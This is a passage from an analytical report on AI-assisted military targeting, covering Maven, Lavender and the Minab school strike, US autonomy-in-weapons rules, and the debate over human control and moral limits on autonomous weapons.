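| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
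| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Most of the increase in civilian deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The added strikes therefore account for 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the other 19 came from a higher death rate per strike. Maven was meant to find more targets and speed up their approval, so one would expect more strikes if it worked as intended.

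But shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump had also designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". His administration relaxed the rules for strikes there, which had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. It also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military made more use of private contractors. Any of these changes could have raised both the number of strikes and the toll from each.

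The rise in the share of strikes that harmed civilians could also be due to chance. The reported fractions correspond to about 9 of the 64 earlier strikes and 31 of the 153 later ones. If the true rate had not changed, a gap at least that large would appear about one time in four.

Maven may also have had little influence at first. By Manson's account, analysts in Somalia soon stopped using the early software, so Maven may not have been in use for part of the "after" period. A better study would compare strikes that used the software with similar strikes that did not, but the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used it. The Intercept accepts that drawing significant conclusions about AI's role is "nigh impossible" without a large enough sample of such cases.

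The investigation weakens claims that Maven made strikes safer, because these figures do not show a fall in civilian harm. Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology is critical to protecting civilians in war. That could be true of the current system, and deaths in Somalia might have risen further without the early one, but Palantir gave no figures in its reply.

Official records would not settle the matter either. The War Horse, a news organisation that covers the US military, reported that US Africa Command had admitted killing only four civilians in Somalia in more than 13 years of airstrikes. All four died in 2018 and 2019, within the two years for which Airwars counts at least 79 deaths.

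Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known American wars. Manson adds that the operational risks of mistakes were lower there. This illustrates the problem with setting L, the loss from a wrong strike, by how much trouble it causes the force. A wrong strike in Somalia might have caused the military less trouble than one in Iraq, but it did the same harm to the people it hit.

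### The vehicle at Barisha

On the night of the raid that killed the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in October 2019, three farm workers were driving through the Syrian village of Barisha, about 300 metres from his compound. Most American surveillance was aimed at the compound. Maven detected their vehicle, which human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. It killed two of the men, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. The third, Barakat, lost his right arm and partly lost the use of his left hand.

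Shabibi links the men's story, which NPR had reported in 2019, to the account of Maven in Manson's 2026 book. The US military rejected Barakat's claim that it had harmed civilians. It opened a second review after an NPR investigation but never released the results.

The software correctly detected a vehicle that people had overlooked. But the commander needed to know whether the people inside were a threat, and the presence of a vehicle is very weak evidence of that. Many civilians drive at night, and this group was going home from an olive press.

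A correct detection can therefore lead to a wrongful death if it draws attention to something nobody has time to investigate. The data were good enough for an alert but poor for identifying an enemy. Without Maven, the commander might never have known about the vehicle. But a vehicle full of fighters could also have reached the raiding party unnoticed, so a commander would reasonably want such a warning.

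The machine could not fire, and nothing in the account suggests that it labelled the men as fighters. The commander made that inference under pressure during a raid.

Maven was first publicly linked to particular strikes more than four years later. After American strikes in Iraq in February 2024, Schuyler Moore, Central Command's chief technology officer, told Bloomberg that computer vision had helped to identify where there might be threats. Airwars cited reports of up to three civilian deaths, and the Pentagon later admitted one. Airwars identified the victim as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student.

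The Independent's *‘We want to use it for everything’* (2026) calls al-Rawi the first civilian killed in airstrikes that officials acknowledged carrying out with AI's help. Central Command later said it "did not know" about AI's role. If a military does not record which targets came from software, it cannot compare their error rate with that of targets people found, so it lacks the evidence to decide whether to give the software more authority.

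### Lavender in Gaza

In Gaza, Israel reportedly used software called Lavender to list people, rather than vehicles or buildings, as targets. The fullest account is by the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham, who interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers for +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call in April 2024.

According to these officers, Lavender used mass surveillance of Gaza's 2.3 million people to give almost everyone a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Engineers trained it on information about known members, and it looked for people with similar characteristics. Being in a chat group with a known militant could raise a person's score, and so could frequently changing phones or addresses. Early in the war, the list included as many as 37,000 people.

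Before approving widespread use, intelligence staff reportedly checked a sample of several hundred names by hand and found about 90 per cent were correct. Officers then treated the list almost as an order. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm it was a man, because the armed groups had no women fighters.

If 10 per cent of the 37,000 people on the list were wrongly included, that is 3,700 people, or about one in every 600 innocent people in Gaza. As with SKYNET, even a low error rate wrongly lists many people when it applies to a whole population.

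Checking for a male voice or name would remove only the women among the 3,700. A man who was a teacher, a police officer or a militant's cousin who had borrowed his phone would still pass. The officer approving the target did confirm the target's sex, which the machine might not have done, but that could expose very few of the errors.

The 90 per cent figure also depends on the cut-off score and the definition of membership. Abraham's sources said that this definition was broader at some times than at others, and that the training data had included some civil defence workers. Suppose commanders lowered the cut-off to add 10,000 people, of whom 60 per cent were militants. The list would then contain 7,700 mistakes, an error rate of 16 per cent rather than the 10 per cent found in the earlier test.

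A strike on a correctly identified militant could still kill civilians. The officers said that the army often bombed listed men in their homes and, in the early weeks, accepted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for a junior militant. If L is nine times M, a 90 per cent chance of a correct identification only just reaches the firing threshold, because striking and holding fire both have an expected penalty of 0.9M. If each strike also kills one bystander on average, the expected penalty for striking rises to 9.9M.

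The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone was a militant. It described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence sources, and said analysts had to examine each target independently. No outside body has published a test that could settle the dispute. A ranked database could fit both sides' descriptions, so the disagreement is largely about how much analysts independently examined the targets.

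An interviewee told GZERO Media that operators accepted Lavender's recommendations "pretty uncritically" after the army had tested the system and was satisfied with its margin of error. This seems to conflict with the experiments on 2,015 Israeli military personnel, who were more willing to approve strikes based on human intelligence than on software. But those volunteers were free to choose, and an officer who distrusted software could still have approved Lavender's targets if commanders had told staff to treat the list as reliable. If the officers' account is true, Lavender is the strongest example of machine authority among these cases.

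### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a city near the Strait of Hormuz. The Associated Press reconstructed the attack in *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*, published in The Philadelphia Inquirer. Staff learned that bombs were falling on Tehran from about 9:40 that morning and phoned parents to collect their children, but many children were still at the school when the missiles hit.

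The attack hit at least five buildings in a compound that also contained a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces. AP could not establish how many weapons struck the school. A United Nations fact-finding mission counted two cruise missiles, while Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* describes three strikes, one on a prayer room where the principal had taken pupils for shelter.

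President Trump first blamed Iran, but video and fragments pointed to Tomahawk missiles, which only the United States was known to be using in the war. By 11 March officials had told The New York Times (2026) that a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible. The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) also reports this finding. OPB's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026), which carries NPR's reporting, adds that the military had opened a formal investigation. In May the head of Central Command said the investigation was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026).

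The Pentagon had still not published it in late October, when EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) summarised the UN's findings. Cohen's CNN article, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, gave the toll from Iranian state media. Published counts range from 157 to 182.

| Deaths | Whose figure | Reported by |
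|---|---|---|
| 157 to 168, with 157 people identified | Airwars | AP, in The Philadelphia Inquirer |
| 157, including 123 children | UN fact-finding mission | EconoTimes |
| At least 165 | NPR | OPB |
| At least 168 | Information cited in a UN communication in July | EconoTimes |
| At least 175 | The Intercept | The Intercept |
| About 180 | Bloomberg | Bloomberg Government |
| 168 children and 14 adults | Iranian state media | CNN, in Cohen |

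Airwars' minimum is the best-supported figure, because researchers spent months identifying each of the 157 people. They were 123 children, all aged 13 or younger, and 34 adults, including 26 staff and five parents. Some of the disagreement may come from the number 168. AP says Iranian state media gave it as the total, but CNN says it covered only the children, which would bring the total to 182.

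### A record about ten years out of date

The school building had once been part of the naval base. According to Just Security, it was fenced off between 2013 and 2016, its watchtowers were removed and three public entrances were opened. The walls were painted blue and pink, and a sports field appeared on the asphalt. The Washington Post's analysis of satellite images, carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), dates the separate entrances to between mid-2015 and early 2016. An outdoor play area was visible on Google Earth as early as 2017, and the school had an online presence for years.

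The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which supplies intelligence to US military commands, had not updated its record with any of this and still classified the building as part of the base. *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says* (2026), a New York Times report carried by the Oman Observer, says officers at Central Command created the target coordinates from this outdated DIA data.

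A US official told AP that an analyst had identified the building as a school as early as seven years before the attack, but that the finding did not spread far enough among intelligence and military staffs. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a newsletter summary of a Bloomberg investigation, says this was because the analyst recorded the finding in 2019 in a system that was not connected to the main military intelligence database. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, identifies a missed note and unconnected systems as the two central failures.

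The military had both correct and incorrect data about the same building, and its targeting staff used the incorrect data. More surveillance would have helped only if somebody had also compared the results with the old record.

The firing rule can account for the age of a record. Suppose that each year 1 per cent of the buildings listed as military change to civilian use. After ten years, an unchecked entry has about a 10 per cent chance of being wrong. If striking a civilian building is 99 times as bad as sparing a military one, the threshold for p is 0.99, so an unchecked entry is too old to use after about one year. The true rate of change is unknown and would vary by country, but at any rate above zero, p falls as the record ages.

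There was also little reason to accept weak evidence. A building cannot drive away, so the harm from sparing it for another day (M in the firing rule) is usually small. That harm is greater if commanders want to hit many sites at once for surprise, but this applies much more to missile launchers than to a building on the edge of a naval base. Just Security similarly argues that the law requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target, and that checking a fixed building in ordinary satellite images was feasible.

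### The checks that failed

The site was probably a deliberate target, meaning one that planners select in advance. Albergotti describes the usual process, based on interviews with former military officials. Central Command maintains a target list compiled over decades, and military lawyers review it. People check the targets again in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If they notice something odd, they can ask for computer vision to compare old and new satellite images pixel by pixel. It is unclear whether anyone requested this for Minab.

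Under this arrangement, old and new pictures of a target are compared only after a less sensitive check, looking at the current picture alone, has raised a doubt. A reviewer who sees a current picture of buildings labeled "naval base" may find nothing odd. The new walls and entrances stand out only beside the old picture. Software could usefully have made this comparison for every fixed target without having authority to fire.

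Legal review could not make up for the missing comparison because, as Just Security points out, a review based on the same DIA classification would not have revealed the error. Approvals from several people are not independent checks if they all rely on one database entry.

Sources told CNN that critical databases contained warnings that intelligence about potential targets in Iran was severely out of date, and that senior US commanders bypassed these warnings and approved strikes. Two of the sources said the commanders acted for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that staff had received repeated warnings to re-verify the old intelligence.

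Speed was a goal of the campaign. Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026) cites a Washington Post report that American forces struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, partly with the help of AI, an average of one every 86 seconds. Staff had prepared many of the targets beforehand, so the average doesn't measure how long they spent on each, but at that pace there could have been little capacity to deal with late doubts. If 1 per cent of the entries were wrong, the first day's list would have contained ten mistakes.

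The office that might have raised those doubts had lost most of its staff in earlier cuts. Wes Bryant, a former official there, told AP that people in the Pentagon already knew the "no-strike" lists of hospitals, schools and other protected sites were out of date, and that the cuts halted work on updating them. Bloomberg reported that no specialist in civilian harm assessed the Minab site before the strike.

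### The dispute over AI's part

In March, Albergotti reported in Semafor that sources blamed human analysts, who had failed to notice changes in satellite images and had either missed public information about the school or failed to add it to the database. The article argued that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake because it can search much more material, and that even a scan of Iranian business listings would have found the school. It also said that the military used AI mainly for unknown or moving targets, while the base in Minab was already on a list.

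Bloomberg's investigation in September attributed a larger role to Maven. According to EconoTimes, people involved in the Pentagon's internal review told Bloomberg that military records still labelled the school as an IRGC site, and that Maven recommended it for attack on the first day. Some Central Command personnel trusted these recommendations too much. Work on proposed target lists that had taken hours in earlier conflicts now took minutes. Erfan adds that some personnel expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, but it raised no warning about Minab.

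Erfan's headline, *Pentagon Blames AI*, goes further than this evidence. The Pentagon has published no findings, and Bloomberg's sources also blamed old intelligence and staff cuts. *Bloomberg* (2026), a summary of the investigation in the Russian newspaper Vedomosti, similarly names three causes: outdated intelligence, satellite images not updated in time, and excessive trust in AI.

The two accounts are largely compatible. People created the false record and failed to correct it, as Semafor's sources said. Maven then put the record into a list of recommendations, and some staff assumed the data were sound because Maven flagged no problem with them. The accounts conflict on whether AI had any part in selecting a fixed target that was already on file. Bloomberg's sources were closer to the inquiry and spoke six months later, so their account deserves more weight on that point.

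Both sets of sources have an interest in the outcome. Former officials and people who work with military AI may want to protect the technology, while officers facing an inquiry may prefer to put some of the blame on software. Only the full report, or the logs showing what Maven displayed to whom, could resolve the matter.

Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software had caused the strike. The error did begin in the underlying data. But staff who expected warnings from Maven were relying on a safeguard that, by Palantir's account, it was never meant to provide, which is a form of automation bias known as an error of omission. Central Command could have prevented this by telling staff plainly what Maven did not check.

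Just Security suggests that Maven could also have "laundered" the existing error. If it imported old DIA classifications without verifying them, it might have made a guess from 2013 look like new analysis. This depends on how Maven displayed the record, which is not public.

*AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Woodcock and Dorsey, 2026) argues that it is too narrow to ask only whether AI mistook a school for a military target. The evidence supports this view, since nothing suggests that an image classifier misclassified the playground as a barracks. Even if the inquiry confirmed this, it would still have to explain how the target list was assembled and why the work went too fast for anyone to check the old record.

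The strike might also have happened without Maven. Just Security notes that the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, reportedly after relying on an outdated map. Staff working by hand from the same DIA database could have put the school on a target list in 2026. But they would probably have processed fewer targets on the first day and had more time to consider each one.

### How much authority the machine had

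The strike fits the first half of premature automation very well. The goal of destroying IRGC facilities was clear, but the data about this building were wrong, and a simple check could have revealed the error.

The attack only partly fits the description of a weapon with authority to act on poor data. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior officials who said that the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons. But Bloomberg did not report that the software ordered or carried out the attack. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a person made the final decision, though this was his own assessment, not a finding of the inquiry.

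Whether an approval added anything may depend on who gave it. A reviewer who had a few minutes, saw only Maven's version of the record and trusted it to flag problems added almost nothing. If CNN's sources are right, the senior commanders knew from separate warnings that the data were old and chose to proceed when they could have waited. That was a human judgment about acceptable risk, and it makes Minab a weaker example of machine authority than it would be if nobody had known.

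It also affects legal responsibility. Just Security concluded from the preliminary findings that the strike probably violated the duty to verify targets, but that a mistake based on old data would not normally be a war crime, which requires intent and knowledge. It considered dereliction of duty under American military law a more realistic charge. According to EconoTimes, the UN mission found reasonable grounds to conclude that the United States had committed a war crime by attacking a civilian object. The warnings CNN described were about old intelligence in general. A warning that this building was a school would be much stronger evidence of knowledge, but the only known note of this was in the unconnected system.

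### An inquiry that few could use

After a strike, the US military normally does a battle damage assessment in up to three stages. The first two ask basic questions, such as whether the weapon hit its intended target. In the third, analysts, usually from the DIA, examine all the relevant images and intelligence. Cohen reports that the first two stages were complete within a week and indicated that the US was responsible, but that nobody had ordered the third by early July.

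Officials disagree about the reason for the omission. CNN's sources called it unprecedented for such a notable strike and said the DIA could have worked alongside the separate investigation. Another US official told CNN that the investigation was meant to replace the third stage, because a body with no part in the strike had to do the work. The officer in charge submitted a report to Central Command in April. The official attributed the later delay to failures that went back years and involved several layers of possible mistakes.

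Meanwhile, Central Command restricted access to what investigators had learned in interviews. CNN's sources said this material could have helped commanders who were still launching strikes avoid similar errors. In Goldfarb and Lindsay's terms, an action should produce new data for the next decision. The military had learned that its database contained a dangerous type of error, but many of the database's users could not see the details.

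AP contrasts the delay with the Pentagon's response to the Kabul drone strike of August 2021. The Pentagon accepted responsibility for that strike and explained its operations in less than a month. Bloomberg reported in October 2026 that senior officials planned to hold back the Minab report until after the midterm elections. By then, critics had raised the Minab strike at a Washington hearing on AI targeting, which Oliverio covered.

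### Changes to Maven

After the strike, Palantir added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target, looking for facts that would disqualify the target. The function is meant to "flag inconsistencies and inaccuracies that human review missed". Some Central Command staff had wrongly assumed that Maven already did something similar.

An imperfect function could still be valuable. Suppose a list of 1,000 targets contains 10 that are wrong, and the function flags 8 of them along with 5 per cent of the correct entries. Staff would then have about 58 targets to examine closely instead of 1,000. Two wrong entries would remain, so treating every unflagged target as verified would be a mistake, and staff would be especially likely to make it if the function worked well for months.

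It can find a contradiction only in material that Maven can read. A recent satellite image or an online business listing might have revealed the school, but the analyst's note could have done so only if someone had connected Maven to the system that held it. Maven also cannot correct the underlying database. If a user rejects a target because of a flag, the false entry stays there until the responsible agency changes it, and another team may use it for another list.

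A flag also helps only if someone acts on it. Before the Minab strike, databases carried warnings about old intelligence, and commanders reportedly bypassed them to save time. A rule that removed a target from the list until someone had checked its record would offer more protection than another warning. It would also slow targeting, perhaps by a lot in the first days of a war, so commanders who want 1,000 targets in a day have reason to resist it.

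The US deputy defence secretary told Pentagon leaders in 2026 that Maven would become a programme of record, with a lasting place in military planning and use across the services. The Department of War inspector general's *Joint Evaluation of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency’s Integration of Maven* is classified. Its public summary lists one recommendation, which is still open and whose text is also classified.

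## What official rules require before a weapon may act

Palantir changed Maven only after the Minab strike. Official rules should instead keep a weapon out of use until it is ready. The main American rule is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. The department issued the first version in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), and has also used the name Department of War since September 2025.

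The directive determines which types of weapon need an extra review before development but bans none, as Lawfare explains. People have often misread it. A former official whose Pentagon office rewrote it recalls in War on the Rocks that campaigners imagined a secret stockpile of killer robots, while many people inside the Pentagon thought the 2012 version banned autonomous weapons.

### The human judgment standard

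The directive requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each strike. A commander who orders a drone to destroy any armoured vehicle before noon has exercised judgment, so the drone in the hypothetical case could meet this standard. The standard sets no minimum accuracy for the drone's identifications.

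Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal, accountability and security problems of autonomous weapons, and found that the 2023 text did not radically change the 2012 policy.

### Which weapons need senior approval

Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The third official is the under secretary for research in the first review and the under secretary for acquisition in the second.

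Whether a weapon counts as autonomous depends on how precisely a person has chosen its target. It is semi-autonomous if the person chose a particular formation of enemy tanks, but autonomous if they chose only a model of tank. A drone that follows a truck its pilot has marked is therefore semi-autonomous, even after it loses its radio link. The hypothetical drone, which may attack any armoured vehicle it finds, is autonomous, as are drones like those that attacked fuel canisters in Zaporizhzhia.

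The directive exempts four groups of weapons from senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that a person has selected
- supervised weapons that defend bases, or ships and vehicles with people aboard, against sudden or massed attacks
- supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels
- weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment

The two exempt groups that operators supervise may fire only at equipment, and an operator must be able to stop them. Patriot's automatic mode seems to fit the exemption for bases, so a type of weapon with well-documented fatal errors can enter service without this review, although exempt weapons must still pass the directive's tests. The limit to equipment would not have saved the Tornado, because Patriot mistook it for a missile.

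The directive is less clear about software that only proposes targets. It excludes systems that are not weapons, but its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon covers functions such as pointing out targets to operators and ranking them. Maven avoids senior review either way, because the directive does not apply to it if it is not a weapon and exempts it if it is part of a semi-autonomous weapon. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues for treating the whole kill chain, the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. That would make it harder to leave out the stage at which the error in Minab entered the target list.

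It is also unclear how often the Pentagon has used the senior review. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense in 2019 that no weapon had been required to go through it. Either no proposed weapon had met the criteria, or officials had waived the review for any that did. After the 2023 update, Breaking Defense still could not tell whether any weapon had been through it.

### How much testing is enough

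The directive requires realistic tests against an enemy who adapts and uses countermeasures. A weapon must finish its attack within the time and area its operator intended. If it cannot, it must break off the attack or request further input from the operator.

The directive requires stricter testing when an unintended attack could have worse consequences, much as the firing threshold rises with L, but it contains no figures. The under secretary for research oversees how "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability" are set. The directive defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission, not as avoiding all risk by never firing. This principle is sensible, but two officials could apply it to the same weapon and reach opposite decisions.

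Proving that a weapon is accurate enough can take a lot of testing. In the worked example, the drone's false-positive rate had to fall to about 0.2 per cent for 90 per cent of its alarms to be correct. To be 95 per cent confident that the true rate was no higher than that, testers would have to show the drone about 1,500 harmless objects and get no false alarms. They would need another set for snow and another for forest, because a result from one setting may not hold in another.

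Much of this work falls to the Pentagon's independent testing office, under the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation. The directive makes the office responsible for setting standards for realistic tests and for data collection after fielding, approving the test plans of major programmes, and judging whether weapons under its oversight have passed. In a memo of May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader, about half its previous staff, which left far fewer people to check the results. The memo described some of the office's functions as redundant and a hindrance to fielding weapons quickly, but the cut did not change the directive's requirements.

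### What the directive requires of data

Most of the directive's requirements on data apply before fielding. Relevant staff must be able to understand and audit a weapon's data sources, and tests must confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram its algorithms on new data. An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, targets, surroundings or expected enemy countermeasures change substantially. This rule addresses distribution shift. If Maven had been an autonomous weapon, its move from the desert to the Philippines would probably have required a new review.

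Before a weapon is fielded, the three officials must verify that a monitoring regime is in place to catch changes in its surroundings, data inputs and use that could contribute to failures. This provision comes close to addressing premature automation. In the hypothetical case, such monitoring might have detected that drones trained on summer photographs were flying over snow.

Monitoring would probably not have revealed that families had returned to one district. It can show, perhaps after dozens of missions, that a type of weapon is becoming less reliable, without showing whether the data about the next target are sound. The duty to monitor data inputs appears only in the checklist for senior review, so it does not cover exempt weapons. For those, the directive requires monitoring of the weapon's design and surroundings.

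Operators must also receive "transparent feedback on system status". This could have helped the crew of the Gettysburg, who did not know that their identification equipment had failed. Such feedback might not reveal an outdated map, because a weapon can work perfectly while relying on one.

In cases of "urgent military need", the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review. The waiver does not cover the separate section on testing, but it removes the review at which officials would confirm that somebody is monitoring the data. Urgent need is most likely at the start of a war, perhaps in unfamiliar terrain, which is when Maven's algorithms performed badly in Ukraine. A legislative provision in ETO AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, requires the Pentagon to notify Congress within 30 days of any waiver and explain the waiver's reasons and expected duration, but the weapon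 might already have been in combat for weeks by then.

### A new version of the directive

On 5 June 2026 President Trump issued NSPM-11, a memorandum on military and intelligence uses of AI. It gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and required a review every year after that. According to CSIS, the directive had never had a fixed revision cycle before. It is unclear from public sources whether the department met the deadline, so the 2023 text remains the best guide to what the rules require.

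An annual review could help if it draws on what weapons did in the field, but it could also loosen the rules every year. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* describes a fierce argument in Washington over whether the safeguards are adequate. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, favours updating the definitions over rewriting them completely.

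Small Wars Journal lists a classified annex among the documents due under the memorandum, and Modern Diplomacy's *What Happens When the US Military Puts AI in Charge* (2026) argues that this annex will settle the most important questions about autonomous weapons. If so, Congress might see the standard, but the public could not check whether a weapon had met it.

### Adoption at "wartime speed"

While the directive was under review, the department was trying to field AI faster. Its January 2026 strategy called for adoption at "wartime speed". According to ARI, the department deliberately judged that delay would be worse than moving ahead before fully resolving questions of safety, reliability and oversight. The department expects AI to process more data than people can, speed up decisions and keep weapons working when communications fail. The Congressional Research Service reports that some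 senior leaders also argue the United States may have to build autonomous weapons if its competitors do.

The department is in effect arguing that M in the firing rule is large. A large M could justify a lower threshold for some weapons, but someone would still have to measure whether each weapon met it.

The June 2026 memorandum mentions both aims. It seeks to "responsibly accelerate" the use of AI (quoted in Tan) and requires tests of security and reliability (Crowell & Moring, *National security memorandum aims to accelerate deployment of AI*). Later orders have mainly concerned speed. In November, Hegseth issued a corrected version of a memo meant to shorten the approval process for weapons that destroy drones (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). In December, a Pentagon memo set near-term deadlines for establishing an Autonomous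 Warfare Command, which Hegseth had proposed two months earlier (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

Faster approval is reasonable for anti-drone weapons, because drone attacks come with little warning and a wrong shot often destroys only a machine. The risk grows where friendly or civilian aircraft also fly, as the Patriot and Gettysburg accidents showed. Faster approval is therefore safer for a weapon restricted to a small area around a base than for one that searches for drones across a region with heavy air traffic.

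### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic's dispute with the department in 2026 was partly about whether current AI is ready to control weapons. The company refused to let the military use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. It said current models are not reliable enough for such weapons. This is an objection to premature automation, since it leaves open the possibility that better models could control them.

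The department held that it should be free to use the models for any lawful purpose, without limits added by a supplier. It then blacklisted Anthropic as a supply chain risk, according to The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands*. Anthropic sued the administration in March.

Under the memorandum of June 2026, companies need federal approval before they disable, degrade or modify an AI system that the government has fielded. According to Small Wars Journal, the memorandum also directs agencies to end contracts with companies that show a "repeated pattern of conduct" inconsistent with its policy. But it also contains a waiver for Claude Mythos, then Anthropic's most advanced model, which the National Security Agency was using. The government thus continued to rely on Anthropic's models after punishing the company for the limits it set.

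The department had a good argument about control. A commander cannot rely on software that a company might withdraw during a battle, and voters can hold a government responsible for its choice of weapons in a way that they cannot hold a company. But Anthropic's objection about reliability concerned whether the model works, and legal authority to use it does not show that it does.

Later evidence gives that objection some support. Kelly and colleagues found that Anthropic's own Claude Fable 5.2 was still inconsistent on easy visual questions, though OpenAI's best model did much better. Their tests did not cover target recognition. A weapon could also use a specialised classifier to identify targets and a language model for planning, in which case different tests would matter.

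The rule against modification also applies when a model in use misreads new data. If a supplier discovered that its model had started to mistake a new kind of civilian truck for a rocket launcher, it would need federal approval before correcting the model. That requirement protects the military from sudden changes, but it also makes fast approval of safety fixes important.

### Warnings to Congress about human approval

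On 16 September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI. Oliverio reports they were concerned that AI is increasingly used to identify and recommend targets, while people have less time to intervene. Critics raised this concern about software that recommends targets as well as weapons that choose their own.

The experiments on supervisors partly support the warning, since reviewers missed many of the machine's errors. A reviewer who adds nothing to the decision could still satisfy a law that required only a human signature. Giving junior reviewers more time would not always help either, because senior commanders reportedly bypassed the warnings before the Minab strike.

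ARI's proposed five-second minimum would make human involvement the default and full autonomy an exception for particular missions. But it would improve decisions only if the reviewer already had good information.

ARI's second proposal deals with data more directly. Before the military awards a contract, a supplier would have to show that its system meets standards for robustness, human oversight and explanation, among others. The supplier would report the results on a model card, a standard document that also describes the training data, known failures and appropriate uses. ARI argues that Congress should act before programmes gain political supporters and units come to depend on them, because limits are much harder to impose afterwards.

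Commanders could have learned from a model card that Maven was trained mostly on desert footage, but not that a particular building had become a school. Suppliers would also have an incentive to understate failures, so the proposal would depend on testers who can check the cards, and the Pentagon has cut its independent testing staff.

### Britain's targeting plans

Britain is also trying to shorten the time between finding a target and striking it. The government's Strategic Defence Review of 2025 promised a "digital targeting web" by 2027 to connect sensors, commanders and weapons. *Autonomous military targeting* (Overton, 2026), written for the charity Action on Armed Violence, criticises Britain's plans for autonomous targeting over human control and civilian casualties. It also faults the Ministry of Defence for failing to record civilian harm.

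That failure matters for readiness, because a force that does not know whom it has killed cannot calculate its false-positive rate. Suppose it carries out 500 strikes, wrongly hits civilians in 25 of them and records only one such case. Its apparent error rate is 0.2 per cent, but its true rate is 5 per cent. If engineers use the strike records to test a new system, they may reject a machine that is better than the existing process, or approve one that is worse, without knowing it. A gap of this size is plausible, since American and independent counts of civilian deaths in Somalia differ by a factor of about 20.

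Recording harm would provide the feedback needed to support any later claim of readiness, including a claim that automation saves lives, but it would not make an individual strike safer at the time.

### The case that no data would be good enough

Many opponents of autonomous weapons would object even if the data were perfect. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, has called such weapons "morally repugnant" (JURIST, *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules*, 2026). In a joint statement in August 2026, Guterres and Mirjana Spoljaric, the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), called the targeting of people by machines a "moral red line" (The Standard, *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons*).

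The moral argument is that killing a person requires someone to recognise the victim as a human being and take responsibility for the death. A machine can only match sensor readings to a pattern. An ICRC expert cited by JURIST said that weapons aimed at people reduce human life to "data, algorithm, sensor and machine operations". On this view, even a machine that identifies enemy fighters without error wrongs the people it kills, so this kind of automation would be unacceptable at any time, not just premature.

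One reply is that much of war is already impersonal, since an artillery crew firing at map coordinates cannot see the people it hits. Defenders of a ban can answer that the crew at least chose to fire at that place and time, whereas a drone that searches for hours may kill someone no human had in mind. This answer applies more strongly to a drone that roams widely than to one that attacks a trench its operator has just seen.

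Another reply is that if autonomous weapons killed half as many civilians as human soldiers do, banning them would mean accepting avoidable deaths out of concern for how people die. Simpson and Müller's standard would permit such weapons. Supporters of a ban can reject the comparison on principle, much as people reject torture even if it might sometimes save lives. The disagreement is then about whether being killed by a machine is a serious wrong in itself, which tests of accuracy cannot settle.

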